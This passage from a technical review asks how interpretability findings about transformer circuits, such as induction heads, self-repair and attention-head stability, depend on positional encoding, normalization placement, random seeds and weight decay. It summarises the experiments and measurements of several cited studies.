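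To test whether the rotation matters, Li removed the sine part of the rotary score from one head at a time. The sine part distinguishes a token one place back from a token one place ahead, while the cosine part is the same for both. Removing the sine part from one head in layer 5 of Pythia-410m raised the loss on an induction task from 0.52 to 2.24. The largest increases in the other models were from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama. Each of these heads was one of its model's two strongest previous-token heads. Removing the sine part from other strong previous-token heads had little effect, possibly because the models have backups for them.

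### A default, not a limit

These ablations show that trained models depend on the rotation, but a model trained without it might learn another method. Li therefore trained two-layer attention-only networks from scratch, using five seeds for each setting and penalties that ruled out particular solutions. In each sequence, a new random rule determined which token usually followed which, so the networks could not memorise the answers and had to learn induction.

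| Scheme | Constraint | Time until induction formed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | None | 600 steps |
| Learned absolute | M must be symmetric | 1,740 steps (2.9 times as long) |
| RoPE | None | 940 steps |
| RoPE | No sine part | About 1.4 times as long as without a constraint |
| RoPE | M must be symmetric | About 1.7 times as long as without a constraint |

Every group of networks eventually learned the task equally well. With learned embeddings and a symmetric M, a head can match the position vectors on both sides of the current token, because the mask hides the next token. A RoPE head without the sine part can use the mask in the same way, and its attention still peaked at the previous token. When M was symmetric but the sine part remained, RoPE itself distinguished earlier positions from later ones, and the head's response to distance was indistinguishable from that of an unconstrained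 head.

The positional scheme therefore makes some solutions easier to find without ruling out the others, at least in small networks on one artificial task. The preferred solution may also change with scale. The small networks with learned embeddings strongly favoured an asymmetric M, whereas the strongest previous-token heads in GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo have fairly symmetric ones. Li notes that the large models had about a thousand times more training data, which may have let them reach the harder solution, but did not test this at scale.

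### How reliably training finds a circuit

Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024) found in *Contextual Counting* that two schemes led to the same circuit but not equally often. Their networks read 512 symbols (zeros, ones and square brackets) and had to count the ones inside each of four bracketed regions. In the best NoPE network, each 1 attended only to the brackets before it. The share of opening brackets among these identifies the region, since it is 100% in the first region, two-thirds in the second and three-fifths in the third. A second layer then attended to the ones in the requested region and to a marker at the start of the sequence, which served as a constant for comparison.

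The best RoPE network used the same circuit. It relied on the slowest pairs of dimensions, which hardly rotate, so it effectively ignored position. But RoPE networks found good solutions much more often than NoPE networks, which often failed to find one. Networks with learned position embeddings did worse, partly because they attended to particular positions that had no special meaning. ALiBi worked better the closer its slope was to zero, where it becomes NoPE.

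Golkar and colleagues trained only three networks per setting, too few to estimate success rates precisely. But one failed retraining of the NoPE network would be weak evidence against the published circuit, as it would be for the 1,024-wide Pizza network.

For induction, the ranking of the schemes depends on the task. Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer networks on prompts with eight labelled examples and a ninth item to label. Replacing learned embeddings with RoPE lowered accuracy on new classes and weakened both the previous-token and the induction heads. To measure a previous-token head, they averaged each token's attention to the token before it:

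strength = (1/(L − 1)) Σ attention(i → i − 1)

where L is the length of the sequence. For induction heads, they averaged the final item's attention to the labels of matching examples. RoPE did most harm when the training data were simple, and sufficiently varied data made up for it. Huang and colleagues suggest that rotations make it harder to learn to copy from a fixed distance, which agrees with the slower start of RoPE in Li's small networks.

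Wang and Sato trained two-layer networks on sequences of 128 tokens and tested them on sequences of 256. A relative position scheme did better than absolute embeddings. The relative scheme adds a distance-dependent vector to the keys, so it is not RoPE. On the longer sequences, average attention to the previous token fell from 0.55 to 0.20 with absolute embeddings, but only from 0.95 to 0.93 with the relative scheme. Accuracy fell from 83% to 79% with absolute embeddings and rose from 87% to 90% with the relative scheme.

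Training on longer sequences of 256 tokens did not fully solve the problem, as the absolute version still failed to learn most of the links beyond position 128. According to the theory Wang and Sato build on, the strength of each link shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Their relative scheme fails on words that were not in the training data because it links the previous position to each word in the vocabulary. A head that matches positions can still handle such words.

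### Concentration in one head

RoPE may also affect how many heads a task depends on. Gu and colleagues trained six-layer networks to estimate the distance between two trigger words, then ablated the heads one at a time. In the RoPE network, removing one first-layer head cut accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other had little effect. The pattern did not appear when a RoPE network learned to count trigger words, a task that doesn't require position.

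The NoPE network did not depend on a single head either, but that comparison is uninformative because the network was only 3.5% accurate on the distance task and had little accuracy to lose. Two other experiments are more informative. Adding absolute embeddings to a RoPE network spread the computation across heads in the first layer, but it became concentrated again in deeper layers. A network with latent attention, which applies RoPE to only part of each key, did not depend on any single head and was nearly as accurate as one with ordinary RoPE (88% against 93%).

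A replicator who changed the positional scheme could therefore find a circuit of a different size, even if the network did the task equally well. They might also find that position is missing from the activations. In the network with absolute embeddings, subtracting the position vectors from the residual stream did more damage at every layer than subtracting random vectors of the same length. In the network that combined absolute embeddings with RoPE, this difference disappeared after the second layer.

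### Looking things up by place or by content

The largest comparison concerns how models retrieve information from a prompt. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) used prompts such as one that places objects in boxes and asks which box holds the hat. They patched in activations from a second prompt, chosen so that the new answer would show what the model had relied on: the item's place in the list, the word "hat", or a direct pointer to the answer. They divided the number of answers based on place by the number based on content.

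Across 29 tasks, this ratio was at least 0.59 in all 13 models that apply RoPE in the same way in every layer. It was at most 0.53 in all nine "hybrid" models, which vary the encoding between layers. The gap is narrow and the models differ in many other respects, so the more convincing evidence comes from three models of 665 million parameters that another team had trained with the same settings:

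| Design | Ratio after training on 16,000-token texts | Ratio after extension to 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE and full attention in every layer | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| RoPE in every layer, half the layers limited to 128 tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| The same limits, but no encoding in the full-attention layers | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Limiting attention did not lower the ratio much, if at all, but removing RoPE from the full-attention layers roughly halved it. Each design had only one training run, so differences between seeds could account for some of the gap. All three models relied mostly on the object's name, so removing RoPE strengthened an existing preference rather than reversing one. Even so, this is good evidence that the positional scheme can change the answer to an interpretability question. Earlier studies of these retrieval mechanisms had covered only models with RoPE in every layer.

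### What a replicator would notice

Researchers who identify heads by their behaviour on short, repeated sequences, as Olsson and colleagues did, could find previous-token and induction heads under several position schemes without noticing anything unusual. The schemes differ in how models behave on longer texts and unfamiliar tokens, in training curves, and in which components researchers find the model relies on when they use ablation or patching. Researchers have to inspect the weights to tell whether M is symmetric, which rotary frequencies a head uses, and whether its keys depend on bias terms.

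Methods that read the weights directly are therefore the most sensitive to the position scheme. Li's measure of the sine part can flag likely positional heads in a RoPE model without running it, but similar statistics are misleading for models with learned embeddings or ALiBi. Behavioural labels also have limits. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) points out that a RoPE head could in principle act as a duplicate-token head for keys at even positions and as an induction head for keys at odd positions. A test that covers only a few positions might miss this behaviour.

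"RoPE" alone is not a complete description, as the settings that Enouen and Galhotra list for current models show:

| Model family | Rotary base | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 10,000 | Every layer |
| Llama 3.1 | 500,000 | Every layer |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 1 million | Every layer |
| Gemma 3 | 10,000 or 1 million | Lower base in local layers, higher in global ones |
| Command R7B | 50,000 | Three layers in four |
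| SmolLM3 | 5 million | Three layers in four |

A paper should also state what fraction of each head's dimensions rotates, and at which frequencies. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with a quarter of the rotations switched off. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 4.44 without the slowest quarter and 4.46 without the fastest, and "75% RoPE" describes both models. Ordinary RoPE scored 4.46 with a base of 10,000 and 4.45 with a base of 500,000. These differences are too small for a replicator to notice a wrong setting from perplexity. Only removing RoPE altogether made an obvious difference, raising perplexity to 4.86.

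The mistake would not show up in the weight file either, because the base and the rotated fraction don't change the shapes of the matrices. An error in the base most affects the slowest pairs in long texts. Over 128,000 tokens, the slowest pair makes about two full turns with a base of 10,000, but only about 4% of a turn with Llama 3's base of 500,000. For ALiBi, the corresponding details are the slopes, which, like the base and the rotated fraction, are not learned weights.

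## Normalization layers

Normalization divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, so each component's effect depends partly on what the others have written to the stream. Ablating one head can therefore make a second head look stronger even though the second head's output hasn't changed. This explains some of the "self-repair" seen in ablation experiments, but studies from 2026 attribute most of the compensation they measured to other causes.

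The placement of normalization affects interpretability tools more than the choice between LayerNorm and RMSNorm. Researchers also treat normalization in different ways when they calculate a component's effect, which can give the same head quite different scores. None of the studies below traces a failed replication to an unreported normalization setting.

### Formulas and placement

The two common kinds of normalization are:

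LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/ρ

Here x is the vector at one token position, μ is the mean of its entries, σ is their standard deviation, and ρ is their root mean square. The gain γ and bias β are learned vectors with one entry per dimension, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) points out that the division is the only part of LayerNorm that neighbouring weights can't absorb, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm pose the same problem for someone analysing a finished model. Models trained with one or the other may still learn different circuits, and testing this would take matched training runs.

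Placement makes a bigger difference. For a block F, which is either attention or an MLP, the two main layouts are:

Pre-norm: h ← h + F(norm(h))

Post-norm: h ← norm(h + F(h))

In a pre-norm model such as GPT-2, the residual stream h remains a plain sum until the final normalization. In a post-norm model, each block rescales the whole stream, including the outputs of earlier blocks. Some models, such as Gemma 2, fit neither description. Gemma 2 normalizes both the input and the output of each block, so Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu had to include an extra gain in its neurons' output weights in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026).

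### One scale for every component

Circuit analysis treats heads and MLPs as separate parts whose outputs add up. Normalization breaks this separation because it divides every part's output by the same scale (σ or ρ), which depends on all of them.

Suppose a head adds 2 units to the residual stream along the direction that raises the logit of "Mary". If normalization divides the stream by a scale of 2, the head contributes 1 to that logit. If ablating a different component halves the scale to 1, the head's contribution doubles to 2. The head then appears to compensate for the missing component, even though it still writes the same 2 units.

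Each block of a pre-norm model reads a normalized copy of the residual stream, so changing one component's output slightly rescales the input to every later component.

### Freezing the scale and folding the gain

Researchers usually simplify normalization in two ways. They *fold* the gain into neighbouring weights, for example by multiplying each column of the unembedding matrix by the matching entry of γ. This leaves the model's output unchanged. They also *freeze* the scale, saving its value from an ordinary run and reusing it after an intervention. Freezing is an approximation, because a real ablation would change the scale.

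A paper that doesn't say which of these steps it took leaves its attributions ambiguous. If the gain along the "Mary" direction is 1.5, the head in the example could receive any of four scores after the other component's ablation:

| | Scale frozen at 2 | Scale recomputed as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain left out | 1 | 2 |
| Gain folded in | 1.5 | 3 |

Leaving out the gain is a mistake, and an easy one to make when reading directions straight from the unembedding matrix. Gains differ between dimensions, so the mistake can also change which head looks most important. Freezing and recomputing the scale are both valid choices. Freezing it isolates what the head wrote, while recomputing it shows what the model would output.

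Freezing the scale and recomputing it give different results even when a researcher removes only the head being measured. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, with value (4, 3), where the first number counts towards "Mary" and the head supplied 2 of the 4. If the scale is the vector's length, 5, the logit is 4/5, or 0.80. With the scale frozen at 5, removing the head lowers the logit by 2/5, or 0.40. If the researcher recomputes the scale for the new stream, (2, 3), the scale falls to 3.6 and the logit drops only to 0.55, a decrease of 0.25.

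Errors of this size occur in real models. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 stretches of text, once with normalization frozen (direct logit attribution) and once with it recomputed. The two results differed by an average of 49% of the effect's typical size (95% confidence interval 30–66%). Two teams analysing the same head with the same weights could therefore differ by about this much if only one of them froze normalization.

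### How much self-repair comes from normalization

In the IOI circuit, backup heads take over when researchers remove the name movers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for similar compensation in ordinary text. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit of the correct next token. They define self-repair as

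self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the observed change and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, calculated with a frozen scale. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 disappears and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

When nothing but the final normalization comes after the head, the observed change is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where S is the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it. The first term covers everything the model had already written in favour of the answer, so a small change in scale can have a large effect. With a logit of 15 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the first term adds 0.30. The second subtracts 0.51 for a head with a direct effect of 0.5. The logit falls by 0.21, and normalization alone has "repaired" more than half the damage.

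The scale usually shrinks after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is because a useful head tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output shortens the total. They tested one late head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, 99% when they used its average output, and 100% when they set it to zero.

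Pythia runs its attention and MLP blocks in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after a last-layer head. Zeroing one such head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively to it. The paper labels this head 10 in the text but 0 in the caption, so a replicator would have to determine which is correct. Overall, Rushing and Nanda attribute "possibly 30%" of the self-repair of direct effects to normalization. They found the rest noisy, with large differences between tokens for the same head.

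Three studies from 2026 separate the effects of normalization from other causes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small by measuring how much each head's importance increases when the name movers are removed. With every LayerNorm scale frozen at its value from the intact model, the known backup heads kept 81% of this increase. Freezing also made them easier to distinguish from other heads, whose importance now fell slightly on average. The backup heads in the IOI circuit are therefore not an artefact of normalization, although about a fifth of their apparent increase in importance depends on it.

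*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides repair into three parts:

D − H = R + B + N

Total repair is the expected damage minus the observed damage, and it is the sum of three terms. R comes from heads that normally suppress the answer and do so less after the ablation, B from all other remaining heads and MLPs, and N from the final normalization. When ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97 logits and B supplied 0.51 of it, leaving less than half for R and N together. Repair also occurred in Pythia-410M when the researchers stored the heads' weights at low precision instead of removing the heads.

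Ahmad and colleagues put the share of normalization much lower, at no more than 4.5%. They gave models true and false statements to judge, and identified one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they moved their activations gradually towards the values for the opposite verdict. The contribution E of a later component followed a straight line in most cases:

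E = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in the intact model and −1 after a full swap, and γ is a fixed slope (not the gain in the normalization formulas). Of the 81 later components tested in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On this account, a component that already counteracted the verdict does so less as the signal it responds to fades, and nothing switches on to repair the damage.

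Some of these components went from opposing the verdict to supporting it. One neuron in Gemma 2 moved from −2.1 to +3.9 under the strongest intervention. Rescaling can't explain this change of sign, because dividing a number by a positive number never changes its sign.

The 4.5% is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's 30% because it is an upper bound for three selected neurons, one in each of three models, and applies to swaps. Swapping one signal for another doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas deleting a component usually does. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a study that deletes components should still repeat its measurements with the scale frozen.

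### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

A more drastic approach removes the changing scale altogether. Heimersheim replaced σ in GPT-2 small with a constant, its average over a sample of text. Doing this in every layer at once broke the model, but it recovered when he changed one layer at a time and fine-tuned between changes. The best version took about two hours on one GPU. Its loss was 0.03 to 0.05 higher than that of a copy fine-tuned in the same way with LayerNorm, which he estimates is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million.

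Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They removed normalization in this order:

1. before each MLP
2. before the queries and keys
3. before the values
4. before the unembedding

They also added a penalty to the training loss that kept the size of the stream similar from token to token. An earlier version without the penalty had worked only on the smallest model. The table gives the loss on held-out text, compared with a copy that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm:

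| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | +0.067 |
| GPT-2 medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | +0.025 |
| GPT-2 large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | +0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | +0.025 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the largest model, GPT-2 XL, had a mean loss of 130 without LayerNorm, although its median was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. A very small number of sequences caused nearly all of the difference, and the problem disappeared when the team filtered out text with tokens missing from the fine-tuning data.

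The team then tested three beliefs about LayerNorm:

**Direct logit attribution.** Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small reduced the error from 49% to zero, necessarily so, because the frozen and recomputed calculations are the same when the scale is constant. The fine-tuned copy that kept LayerNorm had an error of 58%, so fine-tuning did not cause the drop. This confirms that LayerNorm causes the discrepancy, and it makes published rankings of heads in the original model less reliable where they depend on small differences in direct logit attribution.

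**Attribution patching** is a fast substitute for activation patching that multiplies the difference between two activations by the gradient of the output, instead of running the model again for each patch. On 480 IOI prompts, it was no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm, so its errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the network rather than from LayerNorm, as researchers had thought. Freezing the LayerNorm scale is therefore unlikely to make a result reliable if it rests on attribution patching alone.

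Earlier work found "confidence neurons" in the last MLP that seem to control how confident a model's predictions are. They enlarge the residual stream while hardly favouring any particular token, so normalization shrinks all the logits together and flattens the probabilities. In the original GPT-2 medium, ablating any of the three strongest raised the loss. In the version without LayerNorm, the same ablations had no effect, which strongly supports the earlier explanation. Removing LayerNorm also made the model overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53, though Baroni and colleagues suspect that disabling these neurons is only part of the reason.

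The experiments also show that vector length can't fully explain "attention sinks", heads that put much of their attention on the first token. A common account attributes these sinks to the unusually long vector at the first position. In ordinary GPT-2 medium, that vector grows to a length of about 3,600, far longer than the vectors at other positions. In the version without LayerNorm, its length stays between roughly 300 and 500, yet the share of heads acting as sinks falls only from 55% to 45%.

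Heimersheim takes the small increase in loss as evidence that freezing the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour. The results support a slightly weaker conclusion, that GPT-2 can learn to work without LayerNorm. The original model does use LayerNorm, and the confidence neurons are a clear example. A study of one of the altered models in place of GPT-2 is a transfer test rather than a reimplementation.

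### Interference between subspaces

Many circuits assume that a head can read one kind of information and ignore the rest. A previous-token head, for instance, should respond to position and not to the word at that position. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, argue that pre-norm makes this difficult. Suppose the stream is the sum of a position part and a word part. After normalization, a head that reads only the position part gets

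x_position / |x_position + x_word|

The word part is still in the denominator. It drops out only if the total length is the same for every combination of position and word. The paper proves that this requires each part to have a fixed length and be at right angles to the others, a structure it calls orthogonal spheres. Without normalization, the parts only need to be linearly independent.

People who write transformer weights by hand follow a similar rule. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) represents "false" as (+1, −1) and "true" as (−1, +1), so that both have the same mean and variance and normalization preserves the difference between them.

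If a trained model breaks the rule, a head may attend to the wrong token. For example, the right token might match a query with a score of 6 before normalization and a wrong one with 5. If the right token's vector has length 3 and the wrong one's has length 2, normalization changes the scores to 2 and 2.5, so the head attends more to the wrong token. Menary and colleagues call this *circuit collapse*. Only differences between the keys can cause it, because rescaling the query multiplies every score by the same factor.

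They tested the idea on small transformers trained to do addition. In the pre-norm model, 90% of the vectors that heads attended to had lengths within 20% of the median, a narrower spread than in a model that normalized queries, keys and values instead of the stream. This fits the prediction that pre-norm pushes a model towards constant lengths. They then added random noise to the lengths of queries and keys. Among heads that focused on a single token, 1% switched to a different one when the noise reached 11%. In two variants of the model, noise of 7.5% and 5.5% was enough to cause the same amount of switching.

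The experiment shows that circuits would be vulnerable to interference of this size, but not that such interference occurs. The noise was artificial, and Menary and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe the effect directly. A trained model may also have adapted to the natural variation in length.

Removing the constraint did not help either. The two designs were almost equally accurate on familiar problems (91.4% for pre-norm and 91.0% for the alternative), but on the most complex new problems, pre-norm scored 66.7% and the alternative 46.8%. Someone who retrained the model with normalization in the wrong place could therefore match its accuracy on familiar problems and still get a network that generalizes differently.

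### Post-norm and the logit lens

Post-norm causes a more practical problem, because researchers designed several common tools for pre-norm models. The logit lens, for example, applies the final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream after a middle layer. In a pre-norm model, this is the same as switching off all the later blocks, but in a post-norm model, the later layers would still rescale the stream even if their blocks wrote nothing, so skipping them gives the wrong result.

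Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran into this with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose 15-layer transformer treats each square of the board as a token. It uses post-norm with an extra multiplier on the stream:

h ← LayerNorm(αh + F(h)), with α ≈ 2.34

The first attention block's output passes through 30 normalizations before it reaches the part of the network that chooses a move, compared with one in a pre-norm model.

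They rebuilt the lens by setting the output of all later blocks to zero while keeping the later normalizations and recalculating their scales. They chose to remove the normalization biases, which have no obvious counterpart in the original method, and found that keeping them would have changed the share of chess puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The new lens's moves became steadily stronger with depth, from a chess rating of 351 at the input to 2,268 for the full network, which suggests that the lens was extracting meaningful information.

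With the lens, Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles that a middle layer solved but the final output got wrong. An earlier study had shown that the network looks ahead to future moves. Sandmann and colleagues repeated its tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead still worked, so later layers must have overridden the answer. Making the network respond less to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Such overrides could be common in trained networks generally, or post-norm could encourage them. The researchers can't tell which, because no pre-norm version of Leela exists.

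## Initialization, random seeds and the optimizer

Retraining the same architecture with a new random seed usually produces a model that performs about as well as the original and has the same general kinds of attention heads. Individual heads are harder to find again, especially in the middle layers, and in some small models a new seed leads to a different circuit. The optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training, can also affect how consistent the results are. In a study of 1,210 trained models, heads varied less between seeds when training included weight decay.

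A seed can control both the initial weights and the order of the training data, so "five seeds" in a paper may mean that either or both varied between runs.

### Why "layer 5, head 3" has no fixed counterpart

The heads in a layer work in parallel, and the model adds up their outputs. Swapping head 3 with head 7, along with their weights, leaves the sum and every prediction unchanged. Because of this permutation symmetry, a layer with 12 heads has about 479 million orderings (12 factorial) that compute exactly the same function, and ordinary training does not favor any of them. The neurons in an MLP can be reordered in the same way.

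Two teams that train GPT-2 small from different seeds have to decide which heads correspond before they can compare them. Comparing weights directly is difficult because the two models may represent the same information in different directions of the residual stream. Comparing attention patterns avoids this problem, since both models attend over the same tokens when given the same text.

### Retraining 26 configurations

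In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used attention patterns to match heads between models. They trained 26 configurations, 24 of which covered every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLPs or no MLPs, and Adam or AdamW. The other two were GPT-2 small with each optimizer. They trained each of the 24 smaller configurations 50 times on 2 billion tokens, and each version of GPT-2 small 5 times on 9 billion.

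They then chose one model from each set as the "anchor" and scored each of its heads as follows:

1. Run the anchor and another model on the same prompt. Flatten each head's table of attention weights into one long vector, and calculate the cosine similarity between an anchor head's vector and that of a head in the other model. A value of 1 means that the patterns are identical, and 0 means that they never attend to the same token.
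2. Average the similarity over 100 prompts, which ChatGPT had written.
3. Repeat this for every head in the same layer of the other model, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best scores over all the other models in the set.

As a formula, the stability of head h is

S(h) = 1/(N − 1) · Σₙ max over h′ of [ 1/|P| · Σₚ cos(A(h, p), Aₙ(h′, p)) ]

Here N is the number of models and P is the set of prompts. A(h, p) is the anchor head's attention pattern on prompt p, and Aₙ(h′, p) is the pattern of head h′ in the same layer of model n. The order of the heads doesn't matter because step 3 searches the whole layer.

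In the 8-layer model with MLPs and 8 heads per layer, trained with Adam, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the output. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the model.

Bali and colleagues also allowed each head to match heads in any layer of the other model. Scores rose slightly, and most matches still came from the same layer or one nearby, though matches for middle-layer heads were more spread out. Researchers looking for a published head in a retrained model can therefore use its relative depth as a guide, but not its head index.

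Unstable heads can still be important. When the team switched off the anchor model's heads one at a time, the less stable heads tended to matter more in later layers than in earlier ones. The correlations were small and noisy, but if the trend is real, some of the heads a replicator most needs to find are among the hardest to match.

### What a score of 0.70 means

A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated heads typically are. Keeping only the best match raises every score. Suppose a head's similarity to unrelated heads is uniformly distributed between 0.3 and 0.7. The average is 0.5, but the best of 8 such heads scores 0.66 on average, and the best of 16 scores 0.68. This could partly explain why the gap between layers was slightly smaller in models with 16 heads per layer. Several anchor heads can also match the same head in the other model.

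The perfect score in layer 1 is ambiguous for a related reason. Bali and colleagues found that, within a single model, heads in early and late layers resemble each other, while those in the middle are more distinctive. If the heads in layer 1 are nearly interchangeable, almost any of them will be a good match. High stability there does not show that training recreates eight distinct heads each time.

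The team also cut 20 texts to lengths between 5 and 50 words and found that stability dropped sharply as the prompts got longer. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but some of the drop follows from how similarity is calculated. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and a head that attends evenly to every token the mask allows have a cosine similarity of 0.68 on a 5-token prompt, but only 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. The similarity is higher on the short prompt because the mask gives the first few tokens few positions to attend to. Two studies of the same models could therefore report quite different stability if one used shorter prompts.

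Attention patterns also show where a head reads from but not what it writes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes copy-suppression heads, which attend to an earlier word and lower its logit, whereas name movers raise it. Two heads that attend to the same name could therefore have attention patterns with a similarity near 1 but opposite effects on the answer.

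The choice of prompts can also make attention heads seem more alike than they are. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, handles ambiguous words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". One head in layer 3 gave 76% of its attention to the word that settled the meaning, as a head that resolves ambiguity might. But when they inserted extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended mainly to "of", while another head in the same layer still attended to the adjective.

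Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, which could explain why retrained models behave alike. However, they measured the residual stream with centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that ignores rotations, and the heads with cosine similarity. The two scores are not directly comparable, so the size of the difference means little.

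### Weight decay

The comparison between Adam and AdamW is mainly a test of weight decay, which was 0 for the Adam models and 0.1 for the AdamW models. With weight decay, heads were clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the attention-only models. The gains were small in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. The paper shows the size of these gains only in charts.

Perplexity hardly changed, so the wrong optimizer would be as hard to notice from performance as the wrong number of heads.

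Bali and colleagues suspect that large weights make heads less stable. In all 18 configurations with more than two layers, a layer's stability correlated negatively with the size of its query weights, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.96. AdamW also kept the heads' outputs smaller. These correlations can't rule out that some other property of middle layers causes both large weights and instability. Training the same model with several strengths of weight decay would test this better.

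An optimizer's name does not specify its weight decay. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) used AdamW with a weight decay of zero, which makes it equivalent to Adam. A paper that reports only "AdamW" omits the weight decay, which is probably the setting that mattered here. Weight decay also determined whether Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition networks found a general solution.

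The GPT-2 small models also differed in learning rate, which was 0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW, according to the paper's appendix. The main text presents the optimizer as the only training choice that the team deliberately varied between matching models. Either difference could have made the heads more stable, and there were only five models for each optimizer. The smaller models all used the same learning rate, so their results are better evidence for the effect of weight decay. Without the configurations in the appendix, readers would not have known that the GPT-2 learning rates differed.

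### What stays the same between seeds

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new Pythia models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and the contents of the training batches. Accuracy on standard tests was consistent between seeds of the same size. Only two of the 50 models were outliers, both with 410 million parameters, and these were also the only two whose loss spiked during training.

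Individual answers varied much more than overall accuracy, so two seeds can get similar scores while making different mistakes. The team measured how often each model agreed with the original seed using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. For questions with four equally popular options, this means the two models give the same answer about 63% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

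van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify properties such as parts of speech and sentiment from the models' activations. These worked similarly well for different seeds and followed similar curves during training. This suggests that the models represent similar information, but it does not show that they compute it with the same circuits.

Trott's finding that previous-token heads form at similar times comes from the same set of seeds. Trott tracked the strongest such head in each model over training, and the average correlation between the curves was 0.99 for models of the same size trained from different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

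These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise steeply once and level off will be highly correlated. Pythia also has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so one head could form after almost twice as much training as another and still seem to appear at the same time.

Trott's five "axes of correspondence" make it easier to say what carried over:

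| Axis | Question | Result for previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Do the heads do the same job? | They have the same attention pattern, but Trott did not test their effect on predictions |
| Developmental | Do they form at the same point in training? | Yes, as far as the checkpoints can show |
| Positional | Are they at the same depth? | Only roughly: in the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 or layer 4 |
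| Relational | Do they work with the same other components? | Not tested |
| Configurational | Do they occupy the same region of weight space? | Not tested |

Trott argues that only the functional axis is strictly necessary for two circuits to count as the same. Agreement on the other axes gives researchers more confidence that the match is real. Induction heads match on several axes, since they perform a recognisable function, form at similar times, tend to have similar relative depths and depend on previous-token heads.

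Tigges and colleagues showed in an earlier study that a circuit can persist while the heads that implement it change. They followed the IOI circuit through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the smallest model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one after 30 billion, while other heads took over its role. Researchers who analyzed the checkpoint at 20 billion tokens would therefore identify different heads than researchers who analyzed the finished model, even though both groups studied the same training run.

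The three main steps of the IOI algorithm remained. At each checkpoint, the expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of each step's effect, and for more than 70% at the step where heads directly affect the answer. The details varied with model size. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads, but the circuits in larger models did.

Tigges and colleagues compared training checkpoints and model sizes. Their results make it plausible that a model trained from a different seed would also learn the same algorithm, but they did not compare seeds. They also warn that results might be less consistent on harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of solutions.

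### When the starting weights select the circuit

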